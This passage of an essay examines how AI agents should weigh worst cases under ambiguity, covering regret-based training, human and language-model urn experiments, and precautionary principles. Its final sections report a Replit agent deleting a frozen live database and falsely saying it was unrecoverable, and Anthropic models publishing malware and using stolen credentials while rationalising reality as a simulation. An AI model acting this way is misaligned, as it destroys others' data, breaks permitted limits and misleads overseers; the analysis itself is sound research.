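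Regret-based training also failed in some cases. In keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated regret from the agent's own record. Suppose the mouse could open three chests in a distinguishing level but has never opened more than one, and now opens one each time. Its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0 because it has never done better. In an ordinary level where it once opened three and now averages 2.5, the estimate is 0.5. The adversary therefore keeps the ordinary level and drops the distinguishing one. An agent's record is least informative about levels where it has never done well, which are also the levels where training on regret would help most.

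The adversary also can't choose levels it can't produce. When the share was zero, the main version of ACCEL failed, but a version whose edits could put the cheese anywhere succeeded. The second theorem covers every distribution over the designer's set of levels, but only that set, much as the Bayesian guarantees require the true world to be on the agent's list.

### Why worst-case training fails

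Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested maximin. An invented table shows the difficulty with using maximin to train a cautious agent, though it might seem a natural choice. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, and in the last column walls surround the cheese.

| Policy | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese walled off | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
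| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three policies have a worst return of 0, so maximin ranks learning the right goal, learning the wrong one and learning nothing equally. Like the disk failure that no option prevents, the last column doesn't affect regret. A Hurwicz objective would do little better than maximin, because the first two policies both score 1 − α and so no value of α favours the right goal over the wrong one.

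A level can remove a maximin agent's incentive to do better elsewhere even if it isn't impossible. If the best achievable return in one level is 0.3, the agent has no reason to earn more than 0.3 in any other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general result. A policy can be optimal for maximin even if, in every level the adversary doesn't choose, it earns only the smallest possible return that is at least the best worst-case return.

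The researchers took the regret-based methods and changed the adversary's target from high regret to low return. The resulting agents did even worse than the theorem requires, performing badly on ordinary levels as well as distinguishing ones. In the corner task, about 80 percent of the levels the adversary stored had no route to the cheese, compared with about 18 percent of the ordinary levels the generator produced. The researchers suspect that the agents had nothing to learn from because they almost never received a reward.

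Removing impossible levels before training would help with this failure, but not with solvable levels that allow only a low return. Maximin is more reasonable where every environment allows a good result. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies it to agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Training looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable mix of training partners, and that policy does at least as well under any other mix of them. However, if one partner makes success impossible under every policy, maximin again ranks all policies equally.

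Dennis and colleagues give two conditions that together let minimax regret avoid the trap altogether. The first is that every return counts clearly as a success or a failure, and the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread within either. The second is that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Minimax regret then selects a policy that does so too. A designer could meet the first condition by giving all catastrophic outcomes a much lower return than all acceptable ones. The second is harder to meet because the agent must be able to tell which situation it is in.

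### Regret that no training can remove

When an agent can't tell two levels apart and they require different actions, some regret is unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that this can stop the agent from learning. The adversary keeps choosing the levels with the most regret, even though the agent has nothing left to learn there, and neglects levels where the agent could still improve.

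One test of regret-based training has 64 levers, of which one is correct. In some levels the agent can see which one, and the reward is 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. In other levels the answer is hidden and the rewards are ten times larger. Guessing in a hidden level has an expected return of about −9.7, compared with a best possible return of 10, so the expected regret is about 19.7 whichever lever the agent pulls. Regret in a visible level is at most 2, so an agent can satisfy minimax regret even if it pulls the wrong lever when it can see the right one. Standard regret-based training produced an agent little better than this. It guessed at random in the hidden levels, which is the best any agent can do, and failed in the visible ones because it had hardly ever trained on them.

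The remedy is to apply minimax regret repeatedly. Training first finds a policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. It then fixes how the agent acts on any observation it could encounter in the levels the adversary chose, removes those levels, and minimises the largest regret over the rest. This repeats until no levels remain. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round keeps the earlier guarantee and never raises the largest regret on the remaining levels. Their algorithm was perfect on the visible levers. On a simulated two-legged walker, it scored 344, compared with 126 for standard regret-based training and 148 for worst-case training.

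They designed these tasks to have unavoidable regret, which they note hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because crude estimates of regret hide it. Their algorithm also has to know which observations are possible in which levels. But hidden facts are common outside benchmarks. An agent that can't find out whether a backup exists faces the same problem as the agent with the hidden lever. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker version of their second theorem, in which the permitted loss grows by the amount that unavoidable regret in the worst mix of levels exceeds unavoidable regret in deployment. In the lever example, that amount is 19.7 for an agent deployed only where the answer is visible. Since returns there vary by only 2, any policy would satisfy the guarantee.

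Later work has concentrated on estimating regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that the two most common estimates miss the hardest levels. One is high when the agent does better than expected, which is rare in a hard level, and the other depends on at least one very good attempt. Their test case is a maze where a locked door occasionally blocks the only route, so the agent must fetch a key first. They propose an estimate that rises when an attempt goes worse than the agent's predictions suggested was possible, and they build each maze piece by piece as the agent explores it. The combination consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger mazes.

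Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, because their estimate can mistake an impossible level for a hard one. This is practical in a maze, where a random attempt may eventually succeed. It would be worrying in training against rare disasters, because it drops any danger the agent has not yet avoided. New work still aims for low regret across all environments. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes an agent as having mastered an environment when it has no regret left there.

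### Varying the pessimism weight

None of these methods has a pessimism weight, but Saghafian (2021) used one in *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes* to learn treatment policies from the records of 407 kidney transplant patients. A high dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection can cause diabetes, so at each visit a doctor must choose a dose and decide whether to prescribe insulin. The patient's true condition is partly hidden, and the data fit several models of how it changes. The main method estimates what a policy would achieve under each model, then scores the policy by α-maxmin, which puts weight α on the worst case and 1 − α on the best.

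By these scores, the learned policy improved on the doctors' actual practice by 42 percent at α = 0 and by about 10 percent at α = 1. The learned policy's own score also fell as α rose, but this is not evidence against pessimism, because raising α puts more weight on the lowest estimate and would lower the score even if the policy stayed the same.

In a fairer test, Saghafian simulated 100 patients from a known model, gave the learner ten incorrect models, and compared its results with those of an imaginary doctor who knew the true model and the best policy for it. The loss was smallest at α of about 0.25 and larger towards both ends, but it was below 0.6 percent at every α, so the choice of α made very little difference.

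There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 0.25 to AI agents, and Saghafian declines to draw general conclusions from it. The true model's settings were in the middle of the range from which the simulation drew the wrong models' settings, which may favour a moderate weight. The outcomes were also mild, with a year in the worst health state counting as 0.68 and a year in the best as 0.95, whereas the payoffs on the server run from 10 down to −100. Finding the best α required knowing the true model, which nobody in a hospital does.

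The study also suggests two ways to choose α, which can conflict. A doctor's answers to a questionnaire about uncertain outcomes could set α to match the doctor's attitude, or an analyst could tune α and keep whichever value performs best. A tuned α no longer expresses anyone's view of how cautious to be. In the study's second method, α has yet another meaning, because it mixes the fitted parameters of two models instead of the outcomes they predict. That method's simulated score fell from 1.442 at α = 0 to 1.428 at 0.5 and then rose to 1.444 at 1.

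Experiments that train reinforcement-learning agents on an explicit Hurwicz score still seem to be rare. Some recent work produces the two values that such a score combines. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) calculates the highest and lowest returns that a set of plausible models allows, but defines them as separate estimates, with no weight to combine them.

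Language-model researchers more often subtract a penalty for uncertainty. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a system generates several answers and picks the one with the highest value of

estimated reward − λ × (unfamiliarity).

It measures unfamiliarity by how badly one network imitates another on that answer. With λ = 1, an answer with a reward of 7 and an unfamiliarity of 0.5 beats one with a reward of 9 and an unfamiliarity of 3. λ resembles α, and if unfamiliarity were half the width of the range of possible rewards, λ = 0.5 would give the same ranking as α = 0.75. But λ can exceed 1, where no α corresponds to it, and this rule applies when the system chooses an answer, not when it trains. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* shows that averaging several reward estimates and taking the lowest are both limits of a single formula. The formula ranges from the average to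 the worst case and gives no special weight to the best case.

Pessimism in training can also favour a dangerous action. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* shows that one classic method of learning from past records amounts to giving the lowest possible reward to anything the records don't contain. If a company's logs show administrators deleting folders but never archiving them, an agent trained this way would treat archiving as the risky choice and favour deleting.

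### From grid worlds to present agents

The mouse experiments are good evidence that rare levels can determine which goal an agent learns, and that searching for high-regret levels can bring those rare levels into training. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that works on a company's server. The mouse's network learned one small task from scratch, whereas a present-day agent starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal about files, owners and backups. The experiments can't show whether that knowledge would make the intended goal easier to learn or give the agent many more proxies to learn instead.

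Nothing in the grid is catastrophic or irreversible either. The worst a mouse can do is miss the cheese, and a new level starts after at most 128 steps. The experiments therefore test whether an agent pursues the right goal, but not how it would treat a small chance of permanent damage.

The researchers also knew the proxy goal when they built the tests, though the training methods didn't use it. They had a correct reward for every level, whereas people who rate an agent's work on a server may overlook the cases in which deleting old folders differs from deleting unused ones. Training on those cases would then reinforce the mistake.

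Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that minimax regret should work better as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary will find or invent rare levels more easily. Their results partly fit this, since robustness generally rose with more flexible adversaries and better estimates of regret. But the best estimates came from programs they wrote for each task. For the keys and chests task, the program checked 21,600 orders of collection to find the highest return. Nobody has such a program for an open-ended job on a real server, where even the owner may not know what the best outcome would have been.

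## How people and language models choose under ambiguity

A designer who can't work out how cautious an agent should be might measure the pessimism weight α implied by people's choices and give the agent the same weight. An auditor might try to measure α for a finished language model. Both plans assume that an observer can infer α from choices and that rewording the question barely changes it.

The preference for known chances that Ellsberg found implies an α above 1/2, but his bets don't show how far above. Later experiments have generally confirmed his prediction for the original urn. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, reviews earlier work and reports a less regular pattern in other settings. People avoid ambiguity more when the known chance of winning is moderate or high, and when they see the ambiguous bet next to one with known chances. In some studies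 of bets involving losses, most people prefer the ambiguous bet.

### Finding the point where people switch

Binmore and colleagues tested how much of this behaviour the Hurwicz criterion could explain. They replaced the urn with decks of red, black and white cards and told people only the share of red. They varied that share to find where each person switched from one bet to the other. Some choices were between a bet on red and a bet on black. Others were between a bet on "black or white" and a bet on "red or white", and only the first of these has a known chance of winning.

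If R is the share of red, a bet on black wins with a chance between 0 and 1 − R, so its Hurwicz score is (1 − α)(1 − R). Setting this equal to R gives the switching point for the one-colour bets, r₁, and the same method gives r₂ for the two-colour bets:

r₁ = (1 − α) / (2 − α) and r₂ = α / (1 + α).

(The paper puts its weight on the best case, so these formulas convert it.)

| α | Prefers red to black when red is above | Prefers "black or white" to "red or white" when red is below |
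|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 43% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

Anyone who maximises expected utility has the same switching point for both kinds of bet. Under the Laplace rule, which the paper calls the principle of insufficient reason, that point is one third. An α of exactly 1/2 leads to the same choices as the Laplace rule, so this experiment can't distinguish the two.

Three questions placed each switching point in one of eight ranges, which gave 64 possible combinations. About a third of the observations fell in the four combinations around 1/3, compared with the 6 percent expected from random answers. The Laplace rule predicted choices better than any other rule tested. Maximin and minimax regret, which make the same predictions here, did very badly. The data also ruled out a Hurwicz weight well above 1/2.

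Some ambiguity aversion remained. In the best-fitting model, people had a switching point near 31 percent for both kinds of bet. They followed it 90 percent of the time when it favoured the known bet and 80 percent when it favoured the ambiguous one.

The measured rate of ambiguity aversion depends on how many questions the experimenter asks. In one version of the experiment, 73 percent of observations were consistent with strong ambiguity aversion on the one-colour bets, but only 48 percent were on the two-colour bets. Binmore and colleagues counted people as averse only if they were averse on both. Many earlier studies used a looser criterion, which partly explains why Binmore and colleagues found less aversion.

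The answers were steady within a session, with no significant difference between the last round and earlier ones, but they differed significantly between the two versions. The first version described the two-colour bets as "not-red" and "not-black", while the second named the winning colours. These bets were logically identical, but the researchers ran the first version at Harvard and the second in London with a younger group, so either the wording or the people could explain the change. A standard questionnaire on optimism didn't predict ambiguity aversion, so a company couldn't use it to estimate α.

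### Fifty choices per person

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) had far more data on each person. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, they reanalysed a 2014 experiment by David Ahn and colleagues in which 154 people each made 50 investment choices. Each choice was how to divide a budget among three accounts, whose prices varied at random and which each paid out in a different state. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. Someone who dislikes ambiguity can hold equal amounts in the two accounts whose probabilities are unknown, so that the payout is the same in either of those states.

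No participant's 50 choices fitted expected utility perfectly. Dembo and colleagues therefore calculated how far they would have to shrink the budgets before a person's choices no longer contradicted a theory. A score of 0.9 means the budgets had to shrink by 10 percent. The researchers made no assumption about how much people dislike ordinary risk.

| Theory | Share of people above 0.85 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
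|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, equal probabilities | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| α-maxmin | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Equal probabilities, without the expected-utility formula | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Upper limit for models with a belief set | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

α-maxmin can't do worse than expected utility in this table, because it includes expected utility as the case α = 1/2. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having an extra number to adjust. But Dembo and colleagues also simulated people who used equal probabilities and made random errors. Allowing a belief set improved the fit for real people more than for simulated ones, which suggests that many people really do respond to ambiguity.

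The best-fitting α was usually just above 1/2, and few people were below 0.45 or above 0.65. When several values fitted someone equally well, the researchers recorded the one closest to 1/2, so the true spread may be wider. α-maxmin described the choices of 43 percent of people better than a theory with equal probabilities and no α, which was better for 45 percent. The two theories tied for the rest. For one person, who nearly always held equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts, α-maxmin raised the score from 0.66 to 0.85.

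### Why choices don't separate α from beliefs

These values of α depend on Dembo and colleagues' assumption that each person's belief set contains every distribution the instructions allowed, so that each uncertain state could have any probability from 0 to 2/3. If a person privately rules out some of these distributions, the same choices imply a more extreme α, as in Hartmann's example, where agents with different weights make the same choices.

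For a typical person in the experiment, an α of 0.55 with the full range leads to the same choices as an α of 1 with a range from 30 to about 37 percent. The data therefore can't show whether people are nearly neutral about a wide range of possibilities or completely pessimistic about a narrow one.

An auditor would have this problem with the server. Suppose tests show that an agent deletes the folder when losing the only copy counts as less than 38, and archives it when the loss counts as more. At least three descriptions fit this behavior.

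| What the agent believes | α that fits |
|---|---|
| Nothing about which state is likely | 0.05 |
| 90 percent of such folders are unused, and the rest may or may not have a backup | 0.46 |
| 95 percent are unused and 5 percent are the only copy of something in use | any value |

The last row has a single distribution, so α has no effect and all the caution comes from the 5 percent. Kosoy's reduction, which moves all the pessimism into the belief set, is the general form of this problem.

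Suspicion can also be mistaken for ambiguity aversion in experiments with people. If someone thinks the experimenter has rigged the draw against them, maximin is a sensible response even if they have no special dislike of ambiguity. Binmore and colleagues therefore had the experimenter count out the cards in front of participants before the experiment began, and they think this may be one reason they found so little ambiguity aversion. An AI agent that suspects a test or an attack could look pessimistic for the same reason.

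The payment method can also distort the result. Experimenters often pay for one decision picked at random. A person who bets on black in one decision and white in another effectively has a coin toss between the two colours, which removes the ambiguity. Dembo and colleagues cite an experiment in which this method roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion. They think it matters much less in the investment task, because participants can't foresee the prices they will face.

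An agent with an explicit belief set can record it for an auditor, but a language model has no such record. An auditor could prompt the model for a range of probabilities, but the range it outputs may have little to do with what determines its actions.

### Language models and the two urns

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models Ellsberg's simpler two-urn problem. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other holds them in an unknown proportion. The models were asked which urn they would draw from to win $20 on red, and then which they would choose to win on black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times, and all four picked the urn with the known proportion for both colours every time.

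In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3, all smaller models with published weights. They asked each model to choose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unknown mix, where only a red ball paid a prize. They varied the prize and randomized the order of the options. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mix nearly every time, far more often than people typically do.

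Language models could give these answers without being extremely pessimistic. An agent that follows the Laplace rule gives each colour in the unknown urn a chance of 1/2, so it is indifferent between the urns. The prompts told the models to choose one, and a model that breaks every tie in favour of the known urn would give exactly the answers that Bini and colleagues classify as irrational. Tak and colleagues never ask about black, so a model in their test might choose the known urn simply because it expects the unknown urn to contain fewer red balls.

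Even if the models are averse to ambiguity, choosing the known urn 100 percent of the time doesn't show how averse they are. With a prize worth 1 and no information about the unknown urn, the known urn scores 0.5 and the unknown urn 1 − α. A model with any α above 1/2, whether 0.51 or 1, will therefore choose the known urn every time. A better test would vary the share of red in the known urn, as Binmore and colleagues varied their decks. A model that treats every proportion in the unknown urn as possible should switch when the known urn's share of red falls below 1 − α, which is 49 percent for an α of 0.51 and 10 percent for an α of 0.9. The auditor would still have to assume which proportions the model considers possible.

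The version of Olmo3 that answers without first reasoning at length is only an apparent exception. It mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the options, so its choice rate misleadingly suggested that it was neutral between the urns, with an α of 1/2.

Models may also be repeating what they have read, since many textbooks describe Ellsberg's urns along with the usual human answer. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more like people's. In their data, newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but more rational answers to questions about probability.

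### How wording and steering change the answers

If a model had a stable α, changing the tone of the prompt shouldn't alter it much. Bini and colleagues added a sentence telling models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. Across twelve models and six questions about preferences, including the urn questions, this raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered it by about 4. On three questions about known risks, adding a summary of common human errors and an instruction to avoid them lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points, compared with the rational-investor sentence alone.

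Tak and colleagues tried to change the models' emotional state because an earlier study had found that sadness makes people less averse to ambiguity. They either prompted the model to pretend to be sad or added a pattern associated with sadness to its internal activity, a technique known as activation steering. The prompt made the smaller Qwen3 model choose the known urn slightly more often, whereas steering made it choose that urn less often, especially when the prize was large. Steering had a similar effect on the version of Olmo3 that reasons before answering. The larger Qwen3 model behaved erratically.

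The models in these two studies are small or old. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three large models from 2024, well before the agents that companies now deploy. Newer models may choose more consistently or break ties differently. An auditor would need to rerun the test on the model being audited, with several wordings and both colours.

### From an urn to a deletion

A reliable measurement on urns still wouldn't show what an agent does before an irreversible action, partly because the α cut-offs are different. An agent with α at 0.3 and no information about the unknown urn prefers that urn, yet it archives the folder in the original server table. An agent with α at 0.9 picks the known urn, but it deletes the folder once the table includes the disk failure that no option prevents. So an agent can make the bolder choice of urn and take the safer action on the server, or the reverse.

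The worst result in the urn experiments is winning nothing, whereas the agent on the server risks destroying something that already exists, and the chance of doing so may be small. People seem to be less averse to ambiguity when probabilities are low, and sometimes to prefer it when the outcomes are losses. An experiment on moderate chances of a $20 prize is therefore weak evidence of how even its own participants would choose when facing a small chance of a severe loss.

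In language models too, caution in one simple task doesn't predict caution in another well. The smaller Qwen3 model nearly always chose the urn with known odds. But when Tak and colleagues told it the odds of each gamble, it chose largely by average payoff and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains. A prompt telling it to feel fear made it reject every gamble with a possible loss.

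An agent facing an urn problem also knows that one proportion is unknown, and it has two listed options that are equally easy to take. On the server, the agent has to notice for itself that the backup is unverified while it is trying to finish a job, and it has to think of archiving or asking before it can use any rule to compare them with deletion. An agent could have a high α and still delete the only copy because it never considered that there might be no backup. A more relevant test would put the agent in a simulated server with realistic files, leave the missing backup for it to discover, and vary both the value of the files and the burden of asking.

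### Whether an agent should copy human attitudes

There is a reasonable case for an agent to copy human attitudes to ambiguity when it acts for one person and only that person bears the result. An investor who dislikes ambiguous bets can reasonably expect the agent to avoid them, as a cautious client would expect of a human adviser. Because people differ so much, fifty choices by that investor would be better evidence of their attitude than an average over strangers.

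The case for copying people's attitudes to ambiguity is weaker for irreversible actions that affect others. The company sets the agent's weight, a user gives the instruction, and the owner of the files bears the loss. An experiment in which people choose bets for themselves doesn't show how much risk they may impose on someone else. The fact that people avoid ambiguity also doesn't show that they should. If followers of Savage are correct that avoiding it is a mistake, an agent that copies people would make the same mistake.

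Copying a human α is even harder because α is difficult to separate from beliefs. If a designer takes 0.55 from the investment experiment and gives it to an agent with no information about the folder, the agent archives. But the same people can also be described as completely pessimistic about a narrow range of probabilities. A designer using that description would set α to 1, and the agent would ask the owner instead. The human data fit both descriptions equally well, so they don't show which agent copies people faithfully.

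A company can still choose α itself and apply the Hurwicz formula in ordinary code outside the language model. The weight would then stay fixed regardless of the prompt's tone, and an auditor could read it directly instead of inferring it from choices. But if the language model supplies the list of states and the payoffs, a frightening or reassuring prompt could change them.

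## Worst-case reasoning in regulation and in AI agent incidents

A company that sets its agent's pessimism weight α also has to decide which actions call for that much caution. Governments had already faced a similar question over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. Most of the debate has been about maximin and when a regulator should base a decision on the worst case.

### Rawls's three conditions

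The political philosopher John Rawls used maximin to help justify his principles of justice. He imagined people who must agree on how to organise their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, says that maximin is not a suitable guide to choice under uncertainty in general. It becomes plausible in situations with three features, which he takes from the economist William Fellner:

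1. The chooser doesn't know the probabilities, or has only very insecure estimates of them.
2. The chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin secures.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree. Rawls adds that distrusting probabilities is especially reasonable when the chooser has to justify a fundamental decision to others.

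The second condition guards against the defect described earlier, that an agent using maximin gives up any possible gain, however large, for a slightly better worst case. The Hurwicz criterion addresses this by giving the best case some weight, while Rawls's conditions identify the situations where it should have no weight.

### Gardiner's precautionary principle

Under a precautionary principle, governments should act against serious threats before scientists have proved them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a well-known version from the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This version doesn't specify how plausible the threat has to be.

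In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threats are also realistic. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses Gardiner's example of a choice between two options. The first either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and the second either pays you $50 or earns you a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the probabilities, the second is the sensible choice. Gardiner argues that climate change also meets the conditions, because its harms are uncertain and possibly catastrophic, while the cost of stabilising emissions is manageable.

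Without the demand for realism, any imaginable disaster could justify precautions. But, as with any cut-off for implausible states, whoever judges what is realistic can decide the outcome. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrates this with a lake that seems to be dying. Scientists disagree about whether adding an iron compound would save it, and the compound would do some harm to animals that drink the water.

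| Option | Only iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, whose worst payoff is −12. The Hurwicz criterion also favours doing nothing, whatever the value of α, because that option has both the better worst payoff and the better best payoff. Minimax regret favours adding iron, whose largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case and so prefers maximin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

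If a regulator dismisses the third opinion as unrealistic, maximin favours adding iron, and so does the Hurwicz criterion when α is above 5/12, or about 0.42. Dismissing that opinion reverses the advice, which no change in α could do while the opinion was included.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle captures what precautionary practices have in common. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that avoiding risk is a better basis for precautionary principles than disliking ambiguity. If that is right, an agent may have reason to be cautious even when it knows the probabilities. α-maxmin can't express this kind of caution, because α has no effect when the belief set contains a single distribution.

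### Sunstein's objections

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, considers four objections to using maximin when regulators have no probabilities. He thinks two of them have force.

One objection is that the argument is trivial. If a government can remove a danger of catastrophe at almost no cost, it obviously should, and no principle is needed to justify doing so. But real precautions are expensive and carry risks of their own. Sunstein expects that following maximin on climate change would mean far higher energy prices and probably more poverty. He thinks regulators seldom meet Rawls's second condition, which requires that they care little about what they would give up.

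He also largely accepts the objection that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can often say, for instance, that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 and 5 percent. But he adds that cases of complete ignorance do arise and that we are living with some of them.

Sunstein rejects the remaining two objections. Economists have long complained that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. He replies that this objection relies on probabilities, which are assumed to be unknown, though it can succeed when regulators know that a disaster's probability lies in a low range. Others repeat Savage's argument that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' choices also reveal probabilities, but the dogs may not know the real chances.

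He doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10 and 60 percent as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years. He warns that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

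Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much maximin would give up, instead of following a fixed rule. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, compared with a ban. Maximin bans it. Sunstein would allow it if the loss is not serious. The Hurwicz criterion also allows it unless the pessimism weight, α, is above 0.995. Both approaches compare the gap between the best cases with the gap between the worst cases. Sunstein says that decision theory cannot settle the hardest cases, which require judgement. He doesn't propose a pessimism weight, but publishing one would at least record that judgement.

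Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that precaution and trade-offs conflict even when probabilities and values are incomplete. A rule that rejects every option sufficiently more likely than its rival to end in catastrophe can't also accept one such option for its other advantages. Stewart explores using the two kinds of reasoning in sequence, where the agent first keeps each option that has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in its belief set, then applies a cautious rule to those options. On the server, if the agent knows only that 90 percent of such folders are unused, the first step rules out asking and leaves deleting and archiving. The agent then chooses archiving because its lowest expected utility is higher than that of deleting, and this choice doesn't require an α.

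### The conditions applied to an agent

Rawls's conditions give a mixed verdict on the agent that is about to delete a folder.

The first condition holds only in part. The agent may know how many folders are usually unused but nothing about backups, and it can often learn more by running a restore test. Probabilities are unavailable only when the agent can't run a useful check in time.

The second depends on whether the company judges one action or many. Asking the owner guarantees a payoff of 3, while deleting could give 10. The company may hardly care about that difference for a single folder, but over 10,000 folders it could lose up to 70,000 by always asking. It also probably bought the agent to avoid answering so many questions.

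The third condition counts against deletion, where the worst payoff is −100, but not against archiving, where it is 0. Maximin still ranks asking above archiving. The conditions therefore support refusing to delete the folder, but not using the worst case to choose between asking and archiving. A company could use the conditions to decide which actions to prohibit, and another rule to choose among the rest. Gardiner's extra requirement is easy to meet here, since a missing backup is an ordinary fault.

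Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because regulating and not regulating both carry some risk. Defenders reply that the principle applies only to severe dangers, and that acting and not acting are seldom equally dangerous.

Suppose a server's disk is nearly full, a payroll job may crash tonight, and archiving would take too long. An agent can delete a folder, with utility between −100 and 10, or wait for the folder's owner, with utility between −60 and 3. Maximin waits, while the Hurwicz criterion deletes if α, the weight on the worst outcome, is below 7/47, or about 0.15. If the payroll crash has a utility of −120 instead of −60, both maximin and the Hurwicz criterion at every α favor deletion, so even extreme pessimism leads to an irreversible action. Rawls's conditions for using maximin support neither choice, because neither option secures an acceptable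 minimum. The agent would do better to look for a third option, such as pausing a less important job or calling the administrator on duty.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the agent. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and was under a freeze on all changes. The German news report *Artificial intelligence* (heise), which draws on Lemkin's screenshots, adds that his written instructions required explicit permission for any change. When he asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run a command without permission because the database "appeared empty".

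The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry lists significant data loss, but a Replit spokesman told IT Brew (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, 2026) that saved checkpoints had reversed the deletion.

A language model's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. If this one is accurate, though, a pessimism weight α would not have helped. Suppose running the command is worth 10 if the database is empty and −100 if it isn't, and asking is worth 3 either way. An agent that considers both states asks whenever α is above 7/110, or about 0.06. An agent that has already concluded the database is empty considers only that state, so it runs the command at every α.

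The agent's false statement about recovery was too pessimistic, and it delayed the repair. An agent that doesn't know which of its actions people can undo will put the wrong payoffs into its table. If it is too optimistic about recovery before it acts, it could treat a permanent loss as a minor one.

The freeze should also have been enough to stop the agent without any rule for severe uncertainty, but it was an instruction that the agent could ignore. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. If the separation works, it protects a live database even when the agent believes the database is empty.

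### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a much more detailed record. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covers four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

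In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malware in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79 percent to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence that way in its reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions.

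Anthropic had reported three of the cases in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It then accepted that the models believed they were in a simulation, but now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion.

Giving weight to the worst case has no effect once an agent has dismissed the state in which the harm happens. The tests also suggest that whether an agent dismisses that state can depend on what it would have to do if it admitted the danger. In one follow-up, researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was a real outside system, and it answered 5 percent. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent at most. Across all the cases where the model admitted some chance of real harm and was asked why it was going ahead, it went back to claiming certainty 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back 7 percent of the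 time. An agent that applies Gardiner's demand for realism to its own plans could likewise dismiss the one state that would make it stop.

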